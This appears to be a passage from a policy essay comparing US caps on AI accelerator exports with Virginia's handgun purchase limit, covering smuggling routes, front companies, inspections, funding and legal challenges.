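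Customers might still spread their rentals among data centres, as gun traffickers spread purchases among dealers. A developer who rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,000 and stay below the threshold at every one. Those chips would work well for running finished models but would be much less useful for training one large model, because the chips in a training cluster constantly exchange data. If the developer connected the data centres to allow this, the centres would probably count as linked.

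### Where would smugglers go next?

The studies of Virginia's law could not rule out that traffickers replaced guns from Virginia with guns from Georgia. Chip smugglers have at least as many alternatives. A Chinese buyer who can't get a shipment through Malaysia can try Thailand or, since both now require a licence, perhaps a country outside the list of five.

BIS has more power over those countries than Virginia has over Georgia. It can add countries to the list, and it has said it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The list will still tend to lag behind the smugglers, because BIS has to notice a new route before closing it.

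Smugglers can also buy inside the United States. A CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The exclusion for US-headquartered buyers resembles Virginia's exemption for people with concealed handgun permits. It spares many of the largest legitimate customers but gives smugglers a good reason to pose as one. The reporting condition should help if BIS staff read the reports.

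A cap that covered every country, including the United States, would remove most of these routes. It would also restrict the American companies that BIS wanted to keep in the lead, and buyers could turn to Chinese-made chips as China's chip industry grows.

### Few makers, rich buyers

A cap on AI chip purchases would be easier to enforce than a limit on gun purchases. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced accelerators, so a regulator could start its count with the records of one company and a few rivals, while ATF has to deal with thousands of gun dealers. An accelerator also costs over a hundred times as much as the pistols that traffickers once bought in Virginia, so spending $100 to track each accelerator would add less than half a percent to its price.

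A man who has resold six pistols can say that someone stole them, but a large cluster of AI chips is hard to hide. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A front company that claims to run 1,700 accelerators should have a building, a power contract and a large electricity bill, all of which an inspector can ask to see.

However, inspections and labels fail if the inspector is fooled. The alleged dummy servers and replacement labels suggest that smugglers expect checks and prepare for them, as some gun traffickers do when they grind off serial numbers. A location report from a mechanism inside the chip would be harder to fake than a label, but a government with good engineers might be able to do it.

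The main reason to doubt that similar limits would work for AI chips is that chip smugglers can have much more money than gun traffickers. Most gun-trafficking cases are small, but Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Organisations with that much money can pay for lawyers, shell companies and false paperwork in several countries at once, and they can afford to lose some shipments.

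As chips improve, smugglers can deliver the same computing power with fewer of them. But buyers who can only collect chips slowly fall behind, because their early purchases become outdated and their competitors' clusters keep growing. A yearly cap is therefore better at stopping buyers from catching up with the leading developers than at preventing them from ever training a model as good as today's.

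### How far the gun evidence applies

Most bulk buyers of guns and AI chips are honest, so a large purchase alone is poor grounds for suspicion. But ATF can't look closely at half a million multiple-sale reports a year, while BIS could plausibly examine every new company that orders 1,000 accelerators. It could look first at firms with no history, no data centre and unexplained funding.

Virginia's experience is some evidence that a limit can change where traffickers buy. But we can't use it to estimate how much a chip cap would reduce smuggling, because Virginia's law restricted people who mostly wanted a few handguns and could drive to the next state.

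A chip cap would also be harder to evaluate than a handgun cap, because American police send recovered guns to ATF for tracing, while no one in China reports the serial numbers of smuggled AI chips to BIS. Without location checks or something similar, officials would know only about the smuggling they caught and would have to guess how much they missed. A government that adopts a cap should therefore start collecting data on where chips end up before the cap takes effect, as Virginia failed to do with handguns before its 1993 limit.

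The constitutional rulings against handgun purchase limits don't apply to AI chips, because the Second Amendment protects arms. A court wouldn't use the Bruen test to judge an export rule for accelerators. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for its November 2026 rule, including to skip the usual public comment period before a rule takes effect. Companies could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers under the act, much as gun dealers argued that ATF had exceeded its powers by requiring the border rifle reports. The act covers exports, so a cap on what American companies buy for use at home would probably need a new law.

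Politics is a more immediate threat to a chip cap than the courts are. Virginia's first limit lasted 19 years, but a new administration abandoned the chip allowance within four months.
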